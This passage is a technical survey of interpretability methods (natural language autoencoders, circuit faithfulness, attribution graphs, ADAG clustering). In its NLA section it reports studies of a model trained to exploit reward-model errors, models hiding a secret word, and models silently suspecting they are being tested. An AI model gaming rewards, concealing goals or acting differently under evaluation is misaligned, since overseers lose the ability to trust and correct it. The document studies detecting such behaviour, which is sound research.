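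At a strength of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. When the researchers replaced the whole vector with the reconstruction of the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, in a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

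The edited text in this experiment contained the word "mouse", so the edit may have made that word more likely whether or not the model had a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The team asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, without adding any numbers, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of vector. But the effect was sensitive to small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

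### Rebuilding a vector and explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify a state, and that the text may still be wrong about what the state does. They imagine a state described as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description identifies the state, and the second characterises it.

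The reconstructor may need only the identifying part. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only through how the new words moved the vector. A false claim would score as well as a true one if its wording moved the vector to the same region.

In another of their examples, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld accept that the two phrases would not really produce identical vectors, but they claim that if the vectors were identical, the score would give no reason to prefer the more informative phrase.

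One early result fits this distinction. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar autoencoder, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an explanation was enough to find the right activation vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the vectors, classified the same vectors better. Chalnev concluded only that the round trip worked and did not claim that the descriptions were good.

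Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that reconstruction favours true claims. They deleted single claims about the input text from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Both trends were noisy, and the team considers the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

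Šekrst and Geld read the same result as evidence for their own view. They argue that a false claim on the right subject is closer to the original vector than one on the wrong subject, so reconstruction seems to depend on closeness, and true claims do well because they are usually the closest. They also point out that all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test gives no information about claims such as "the model is planning a rhyme", which readers most want to check.

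They also have an answer to the poem experiment. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the vector, and the new vector changed the rhyme, so the original state was causally connected to the rhyme. But the researchers had to alter the model and read its output to learn this, because the reconstruction score could not have shown it. In the reward experiment, the altered state might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain numbers, and all of these could respond to the edit in the same way.

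An explanation of one vector at one token is harder to test than an explanation of a neuron. A neuron's explanation has to hold for every text, so researchers can test it on texts that the explainer has never seen, and a false explanation will eventually lead to a wrong prediction. An explanation of a single vector gives no predictions about other texts, so the main ways to test it are reconstruction, comparison with the input and intervention.

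This objection concerns the score, but some of the evidence for NLAs doesn't depend on the score. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and in one prompt they did so before the word "vodka", the only plausible cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples.

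NLAs have also helped in tests where researchers planted the answer. In one test, an AI agent had to discover why an altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The model had learned to exploit known errors in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found this reason in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents with other interpretability tools found it in less than 3%. The researchers made this NLA from the altered model itself, so it may have drawn partly on what its own weights retained from that training.

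In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that had been given a secret word to conceal. They fed the verbalizer of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) the difference between such a model's activation vector and the original model's. For most of the models, the verbalizer's text revealed the word. Further training on such differences improved the results on models the NLA had not encountered.

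In these successful cases, someone could check the answer. Šekrst and Geld object that people most want to use NLAs in cases where the answer can't be checked. Anthropic uses NLAs to estimate how often a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the explanations indicated such suspicion on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The figure also moved in the expected direction when researchers made the test prompts more realistic. But a state that represented only the artificial style of a prompt would produce the same pattern, and nobody can check what the model actually suspects.

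### An NLA that started from false statements

A 2026 experiment tested how much the explanations depend on the summaries that Claude writes for the first stage of training. The researchers trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. One NLA started from ordinary summaries, and another started from statements by Claude that were related to the text but false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

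Both NLAs then went through the same reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.8 judged their statements on 1,000 new texts, counting a statement as plausible if it was true of the text.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

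The second NLA rebuilt the vectors almost as well as the first, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A reader could not have told from the FVE alone that one of the two had started from false statements. This is close to the case that Šekrst and Geld describe, except that these statements were about the text, so anyone can check them.

But the ordinary NLA was poor too, with more than 92% of its statements implausible. The NLA for Opus 4.6 did much better, despite a lower FVE of about 0.61. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. The Qwen model is small and fairly old, and the researchers used only a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's standard setup for that model. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment on a large model.

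Plausibility in this experiment also means that a statement is true of the input text, not that it is true of the model's internal processing. A statement that is false of the text could still describe something the model represents, although this seems unlikely for most of the examples.

The false summaries also contained some truth, because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods. These words may carry most of the useful information, since an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have helped, because they were usually on a related subject and the reconstructor could learn which falsehoods go with which texts.

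Reinforcement learning seems to remove statements that don't help rebuild the vector, but it may keep false ones that do. In another version of the experiment, every summary ended with the sentence that Carthage must be destroyed, and this sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps. It was identical for every text, so it didn't help the reconstructor.

Researchers disagree about whether longer training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat in the Claude models, while the writing got worse. In the Qwen experiment, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6%. Lek, Xia and colleagues also treat the growth of false claims as a problem and propose a different reward in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026).

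Their reason is that an explanation usually fits many vectors, but the ordinary reconstructor produces only one. For example, if a vector were a single number, one explanation might fit the values 4 and 6 equally well, while another might fit a bell-shaped range of values around 5 with the same variance. The best single guess is 5 in both cases, with the same average error, so the ordinary reward can't distinguish the two explanations. Their version, Flow-NLA, models the whole distribution of vectors that fit an explanation and rewards the verbalizer accordingly. In tests on three families of open models, it was as useful as the ordinary kind, and false claims and writing faults increased less.

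Another approach is to judge each claim separately. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) counts a claim as faithful only if it is true of the activation vector and grounded in it, regardless of the whole explanation's reconstruction score. This standard is stricter, but it requires a way to establish what is true of a vector.

### Advice on use, and costs

Anthropic lists false explanations as the most important limitation of NLAs. A reader can easily catch invented details about the input by checking the original text, but false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to detect. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the explanations for general themes instead of relying on single claims, and try to confirm a finding by other methods before they fully trust it.

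Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because such claims were more likely to be true in their tests. They followed their own advice when studying a case in which Opus 4.6 gave the right answer to a sum and ignored the wrong one returned by a rigged tool. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out its answer before using the tool. The team confirmed this with an attribution graph, a more laborious method that traces how a model's features influence one another and the output.

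Šekrst and Geld want such checks to become a fixed part of the method. They would report the identifying and characterising parts of an explanation separately and mark every characterisation as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. A researcher could use the reconstructor to help test a claim by editing it and seeing whether the reconstructed vector changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for that claim. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors, as in the poem experiment, and see whether the behaviour changes as the claim implies. Šekrst and Geld would also publish the rate of false claims about the input as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check.

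The other limitation Anthropic names is the amount of computation required. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token in a 10,000-token text would mean generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token in longer texts. By contrast, a neuron's label costs a few cents at most and applies, though imperfectly, to every later text.

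An NLA can also produce something like an ordinary label. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) report giving a verbalizer the direction of a single SAE feature instead of a full activation vector. The verbalizer sometimes produced a reasonable explanation that matched the texts on which the feature fires most. Lin and Chanin stress that these trials were unscientific and that they don't know why the method sometimes works. When they converted a feature's existing label into a vector, the vector almost always matched the feature poorly.

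An NLA leaves much of a question about one neuron unanswered. It describes what a layer's state contains at one token, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that it can't show which part of the vector led to which part of the text, so it doesn't identify the neurons responsible. It also can't show how representations combine from one layer to the next. That requires following the connections between units, as researchers do when they explain a circuit. They sometimes also write a profile of each unit's role for a particular prompt.

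## Explaining circuits instead of single neurons

A circuit explanation describes how several units together produce one behaviour. The argument for this approach is that a unit's role lies in what it receives from other units and what it passes on. Even a perfect account of when the unit fires doesn't explain either of these.

Two hypothetical models classify reviews as positive or negative. Each has three units with perfect labels: A fires on "not", B on "good", and C on "not good". In the first model, C gets its input from A and B and pushes the answer towards "negative". In the second, C fires on the same texts, but nothing later in the model depends on it, and another unit determines the answer. The labels are true of both models, but ablating C changes the scores for "positive" and "negative" only in the first.

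### Circuit faithfulness and completeness

A circuit's nodes are units, such as neurons, features or attention heads. Its edges are the connections through which one unit affects another. In the first invented model, A and B each have an activation of 1 on the text "not good". C adds the two together, subtracts 1 and turns any negative result into zero:

$$C = \max(0,\; A + B - 1) = 1$$

The model also has two units outside this circuit. D fires when A is active but C isn't, as in "not funny", so its activation is max(0, *A* − *C*). E has an activation of 1 on every text. The behaviour to explain is the margin *m*, meaning the model's score for "negative" minus its score for "positive":

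$$m = 8C + 6D + 2E$$

On "not good", D is silent and the margin is 10.

To measure circuit faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. With *M* for the whole model, *S* for the circuit and ∅ for the model with every unit ablated,

$$\text{faithfulness}(S) = \frac{m(S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If ablation means setting activations to zero, the circuit of A, B and C has a margin of 8, and the fully ablated model has a margin of 0. The circuit's faithfulness is 8/10, or 0.8.

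A faithful circuit can still lack units that matter. If a circuit is complete, removing any set *K* of its units should have about the same result in the circuit as in the whole model. The largest difference measures how incomplete it is:

$$\text{gap}(S) = \max_{K \subseteq S}\; \bigl|\, m(S \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K) \,\bigr|$$

Removing C from the invented circuit leaves a margin of 0. Removing C from the whole model makes D fire, which leaves a margin of 6 + 2 = 8, so the gap is 8. Adding D to the circuit reduces the gap to 2 but leaves faithfulness at 0.8, because D does not fire on "not good" as long as C works. Someone who looked only at faithfulness would have no reason to include D.

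Both measures depend on the kind of ablation. Suppose researchers ablate units by fixing them at their average activations over many texts, which are 0.1 for C, 0.3 for D and 1 for E. The circuit's margin is then 8 + 1.8 + 2 = 11.8, and the fully ablated model's is 0.8 + 1.8 + 2 = 4.6. The circuit's faithfulness is now (11.8 − 4.6) / (10 − 4.6), or 1.33, as if it did the task better than the full model.

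### From vision models to learned features

Research on circuits began with image models. In *Zoom in* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues claimed that neural networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from the then-dominant method of highlighting the pixels that mattered most to a model's answer.

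Kevin Wang and colleagues applied the approach to a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which identified the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes the sentence about Mary and John. The circuit has 26 attention heads, which the researchers sorted into seven groups by function. They also tested whether the circuit was faithful, complete, and minimal (containing no unnecessary parts).

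An attention head can do several unrelated jobs, just as a neuron can. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues therefore used SAE features as the nodes in their circuits, which let them read a circuit and then edit it. In one experiment, they improved a classifier by removing features that a person judged irrelevant to its task. Other researchers have built circuits from plain neurons.

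### When circuit faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Searching for circuits by hand is slow, so researchers have written software to find them. The software produces many candidates, and researchers usually choose among them by a faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reported that the worse of two circuits can get the better score.

They compared circuits of the same size for the same task. On 100 prompts, they measured how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the whole model's:

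$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_S)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, is zero when two distributions are identical, so a higher score means a closer match. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the whole model or, in a task about comparing years, how often its answer was correct. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked when the circuit with the higher score did worse on this second test.

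Four of the tasks use language models in which earlier researchers had found circuits by hand, including the circuit for names. The other ten use small models that contain a known computation. In each run, the researchers replaced the signals outside the circuit with activations from another prompt, with averages or with zeros. They always used activations from another prompt for the second test.

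Geng and colleagues first tested the score without search software, by taking each known circuit and swapping some of its parts for the same number of parts from outside it. The known circuit for names has 963 edges and agreed with GPT-2 small on 99% of new prompts, and the edited versions generally did worse the more parts had changed. When the replacement activations came from another prompt, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits in the four language-model tasks. When they were zeros, it misranked 53.4% of pairs in the task about years, which is no better than chance. In these misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score was on average 26 percentage points less accurate than the other.

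The second experiment compared circuits found by four search programs. The table shows the share of misranked pairs in the language-model tasks and how much worse the preferred circuit did on average when the replacements came from another prompt.

| Search method | Misranked, other prompt | Average loss, other prompt | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
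| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The score is wrong fairly often in the first two columns of results, but most of the errors matter little. Some disagreement is also inevitable, because a tiny change in probabilities can flip a close answer while a larger change elsewhere doesn't affect the answer. The errors are harder to justify when the replacements are averages or zeros. Two other common scores, based on differences between the correct answers and the alternatives, had similar error rates when the replacements came from another prompt.

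Geng and colleagues argue that circuit scores can mislead because of what they call context distortion. Ablation replaces the signals a circuit receives from the rest of the model with ones that may not suit the prompt. A circuit can then score well because it handles the replacement signals, even if it is worse at reproducing the model's answers.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that were still misranked on new prompts. They restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. In 96 cases, they found a combination that gave the better circuit the better score, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough, and often these were the connections into a single unit.

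This is good evidence that the replacements cause many of the errors, although the restored signals may also have given the circuits information they would not have computed themselves. The second test is also limited, because a circuit can give the same answers as the model through a different mechanism. The study therefore shows that a circuit can get a higher score than one that reproduces the model's answers better, but it does not show which circuit is closer to the real mechanism. The study is recent, so other researchers have had little time to respond.

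### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph explains how a model arrived at one output for one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and describe it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They check a graph mainly by changing particular features in the original model and observing the effects, rather than by a single faithfulness score.

The first step is to train a replacement model in which features take over the work of the MLP neurons. SAEs are less suitable for this because they rewrite a layer's state without showing how the model computed it. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, lets a feature at one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With *x* for the input at layer ℓ, *a* for the feature activations and *ŷ* for the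 predicted MLP output,

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises many active features. The largest transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model from 2024, has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

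A cross-layer feature can replace a long chain of similar features. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders reduced this path to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits how the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and how the two kinds then reinforce each other.

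The graph describes a replacement model rather than the original. In tests on an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the prompts, although the researchers had left out the easiest ones. They therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt by copying the original's attention patterns and adding back whatever the replacement gets wrong as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The corrected version has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may still compute it by a different mechanism.

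Attention patterns determine how much information each token takes from earlier tokens. Once the researchers freeze them, each feature's direct effect on a later feature is a simple product. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is the source's activation multiplied by a weight, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input *h*:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

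Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5. The edge between them contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the input of "Texas". If a "state" feature contributes 1.5 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total input is 4, and "Dallas" accounts for half of it.

Because attention is frozen, the graph can't show why the model took information from one token and not another. In one example, Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked when World War II ended and correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The researchers had to investigate further to find features that fire on correct answers. They consider their graphs essentially useless in cases like this.

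The full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They first estimate how much each node influences the output along every path. If "Dallas" supplies half of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to a feature that promotes "Austin", the influence along this path is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. They then keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This usually leaves one in ten nodes and about one in 500 edges, though that is often still hundreds of nodes.

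Finally, the researchers label the remaining features and group them by hand into supernodes. For example, they gave the model the made-up name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and had it complete the acronym. Three features fired on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered here, and all three promoted the same later features, so the researchers treated them as one supernode. On another prompt, their differences might matter.

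### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote the name of a capital. The two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses this chain.

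Labels alone would not have revealed this, because active features for Dallas, Texas, capitals and "Austin" fit two explanations. The model might have worked out the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, with the Texas features playing no part. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens if someone replaces Texas with another state.

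Lindsey and colleagues ran the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to find California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Memorising Dallas and Austin as a pair can't explain this answer, because the prompt still contained "Dallas".

Suppressing one supernode at a time also gave results that fit the graph. When the "Dallas" features were suppressed, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. The researchers had chosen their labels and groups before these tests, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results.

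These interventions partly answer the objection about the substitute model. Šekrst and Geld accept that the original model answers "Sacramento", and that a misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that don't occur. But the features the researchers change still belong to the transcoder. A mechanism that the model doesn't use would pass as well as the model's own if both gave the same outputs in every test.

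Some of the agreement also comes from the way the researchers intervene, because suppressing a feature almost automatically has the predicted effect on the features it connects to directly. The informative results are those further along, especially changes in the model's answer. The test of these was lenient, since the researchers often had to push features to negative values instead of zero to change the answer, and they usually reported the layer where the intervention had the most effect.

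Broader checks gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the corrected replacement model and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more with each layer. The Dallas experiment is therefore strong evidence for one route to the answer, but long chains of features in a graph need to be tested separately.

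### A label that the circuit corrects

Addition is another case where connections help explain what a model does. Claude Haiku 3.5 works out "36+59=" along parallel paths. Some paths estimate the size of the sum, and another finds its last digit. The paths then combine to give 95.

A single feature can't detect that two numbers add up to 5 directly from features for the numbers. Its input is the sum of one amount for the first number, *u*, and another for the second, *v*. The inputs for four small problems must therefore satisfy

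$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

If 1+4 and 2+3 both exceed the feature's threshold, at least one of 1+3 and 2+4 must exceed it too, so the model needs an intermediate step to pick out only the pairs that sum to 5. The researchers found features that provide this step. One fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates features for sums that end in 5. A feature for 7 and 8 also provides input to those later features.

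From text examples alone, the researchers had mistaken the 6-and-9 feature for one that detects sums ending in 5, since a number ending in 5 follows in either case. Plotting the feature's activation on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 let them correct the label. Better evidence about when the feature fires was enough to fix its label, as a defender of single-unit explanations would expect. Its connections also show what the feature is for and what would happen without it.

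The researchers also tested this path by suppressing the features for the final 6 in "36". The model then answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the final 9 in "59", the model answered 91, where we would expect 92 by the same reasoning.

### One prompt at a time

Each attribution graph applies to a single prompt, because both the error nodes and the frozen attention patterns come from that prompt. A feature that seems general may be absent from another prompt's graph. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

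They also tried to explain connections that hold for every prompt by reading the replacement model's weights directly. This worked for addition, where they could restrict the search to features that fire on addition problems. But in general, many of the strongest weights connect features that never fire together, so these weights probably have no effect. Filtering out these pairs makes the connections easier to read, but it can also discard a connection that matters because one feature stops the other from firing.

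Inactive features also cause problems when explaining a single prompt, because an attribution graph normally includes only active ones. Claude Haiku 3.5 has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. This suppression was found by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The graph for Jordan would have omitted the suppressed features unless someone already suspected they mattered.

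Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, but even they explain only a small part of what the model does. The simplified diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that detect a maths problem, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams alone could reproduce.

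Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs, and researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work, according to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues on Neuronpedia. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that the method's training takes about 210 hours on one high-end graphics processor for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

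Researchers do that work once, but they have to interpret every graph anew. Šekrst and Geld consider intervention a valid standard in theory but object that it doesn't scale, since a production model has millions of features and people use it billions of times a day. Ameisen and colleagues tried to save labour by using software to group features by their output weights or their connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

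## Writing circuit explanations automatically

An attribution graph explains little until someone has grouped its nodes and named the groups. A graph can have tens to thousands of nodes, and *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) cites an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to analyze one prompt.

Naming is also hard because a unit's short label may not fit what it does on a particular prompt. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the country containing Munich is" with "Berlin", and the graph has six neurons, A to F. Neuron B is labeled "beer" because texts about brewing activate it most, but on this prompt it fires because of "Munich" and promotes "Berlin". Neuron E got the label "money and investment" from texts about financial capital, but here it helps the model name a capital city. Someone who read only the labels would probably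 leave both neurons out of the explanation.

### Attribution profiles

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by describing what each neuron does on a chosen set of related prompts. It works directly on MLP neurons, mainly those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so it needs no transcoder. It keeps the neurons that contribute most to the model's top five next tokens and computes an attribution profile for each.

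A profile consists of two lists of numbers. The first gives the contribution of each token in the prompt to the neuron's activation, and the second gives the neuron's contribution to the model's score for each likely next token:

$$\text{input}_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = a\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial a}$$

Here *a* is the neuron's activation, *x<sub>i</sub>* stands for the numbers that represent token *i*, and *z<sub>j</sub>* is the score for next token *j*. If a neuron's activation is 2 and each unit of activation raises the score for "Berlin" by 1.5, the neuron contributes 3 to "Berlin". The invented neurons might have these profiles:

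| Neuron | Short label | Input from "capital" | Input from "Munich" | Output to "Berlin" | Output to "Germany" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Germany | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B | beer | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C | Munich | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| D | say a capital city | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| E | money and investment | 3 | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| F | Germany | 0 | 3 | −4 | −3 |

Arora and colleagues argue that descriptions based on a neuron's strongest activations focus too much on the token where the neuron fires. They took 128 neurons from each layer of Llama and traced what made them fire. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Neurons in early layers also often affected predictions later in the text.

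These are good reasons to trace inputs and outputs, but the team doesn't report how descriptions based on the strongest activations would have scored on the same groups of neurons, so the advantage of profiles is plausible but unmeasured. The profiles also ignore the marker at the start of every text, although most of the input in later layers traces back to it.

### From profiles to supernodes

ADAG then groups neurons with similar profiles. For each pair, it calculates the cosine similarity of their inputs, *u*, and of their outputs, *v*, and replaces negative values with zero. It combines the two with a harmonic mean:

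$$S = \frac{2uv}{u+v}$$

Neurons A and B both get their input from "Munich", so *u* is 1. Their outputs are (4, 3) and (3, 4), so *v* is 24/25, or 0.96, and *S* is 0.98. A and D promote similar tokens (*v* = 0.8) but get their input from different words (*u* = 0). Their harmonic mean, *S*, is 0, whereas a plain average would be 0.4. A and F get their input from the same source but have opposite effects, so *S* is also 0 for them.

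The software averages *S* over all prompts in which both neurons appear. It then applies spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links of different strengths and divides the network where the links are weak. The invented neurons form three clusters: A, B and C; D and E; and F alone.

On a real set of questions about state capitals, almost no pairs within ADAG's 64 clusters had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10% for k-means, a standard clustering method. ADAG's clusters were also much more equal in size, but they were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was only 0.19, where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters and about 0 means overlapping ones. Researchers still have to choose the number of clusters by hand.

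To describe a cluster, ADAG averages its members' profiles and applies the explain-and-simulate method to the averages. For inputs, it uses the small Llama models that Choi and colleagues trained to label single neurons. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes candidate descriptions of the tokens the cluster promotes or suppresses, then predicts the strength of each effect from the description alone. ADAG keeps the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the real profile. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the input and output descriptions into a label of one to three words.

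Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that researchers had put together by hand. The input descriptions scored about the same, at 0.77 for ADAG and 0.78 for the expert. ADAG did better on outputs, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. But its figures are for the best of 20 candidates, and the same model wrote and read the output descriptions, so these scores may overstate its lead on outputs.

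ADAG combines two of the proposed replacements for short labels. Its explanations are conditional on the chosen prompts, and they describe what units receive and what they pass on. A set of prompts also covers more than a single attribution graph does, without requiring one description to hold for all text.

### What the clusters do

Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues set the activations in one cluster at a time to zero. Zeroing the cluster labelled "capital city first token" changed the model's answer to "Texas". Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other clusters had little effect when zeroed. These results fit the labels, which were generated automatically, as were the clusters.

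The final shortening can remove details needed to predict a cluster's effects. One cluster is labeled "not[southern capitals]", meaning that it suppresses them. Zeroing it made "Austin" slightly more likely, as expected. But on a question whose answer is Atlanta, zeroing it lowered the probability of "Atlanta" to 26.6%, compared with about 34% when the researchers zeroed clusters that hardly matter, and raised the probability of "Georgia". The longer output description explains this, because it lists state names, including Georgia, among the tokens that the cluster suppresses.

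In a larger model, Qwen3 32B, zeroing a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. The label gives no reason to expect this effect, but the cluster apparently helps with capitals in general.

The team also studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous medical advice. In it, a hurried user complains about "ridiculous" advice and can't remember which of five leftover pills to take. ADAG sorted the neurons active on about 150 versions of this prompt into 20 clusters. The researchers then zeroed or doubled each cluster and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge 50 answers after each change. With no clusters changed, 28% of answers were harmful.

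| Cluster label | Harmful answers when zeroed | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two labels are useful. The 13 neurons in the first cluster respond to the word "pills" and seem to steer the model towards caution, while the second cluster responds to "ridiculous" and has the opposite effect. But the last two labels lead to wrong predictions. Removing the "safety deflection" cluster should have made harmful answers more common, but it eliminated them, and removing the "unsafe" framing cluster doubled them.

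Both misleading labels match the correlations across versions of the prompt. Harmful answers were less common when the "safety deflection" cluster was more influential, and somewhat more common when the "unsafe" cluster was. The interventions contradict those correlations, so someone trying to make the model safer would have needed the interventions as well as the labels.

On addition problems, ADAG found clusters with labels such as "sums near 42", a cluster that is active when the model adds 18 and 24. Zeroing or doubling any single cluster left 42 as the most likely answer. The clusters may matter little, or the model may reach the sum by several parallel paths, as Claude Haiku 3.5 does. Like other attribution graphs, ADAG's don't explain why the model attends to some tokens rather than others.

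### Grouping units by their labels

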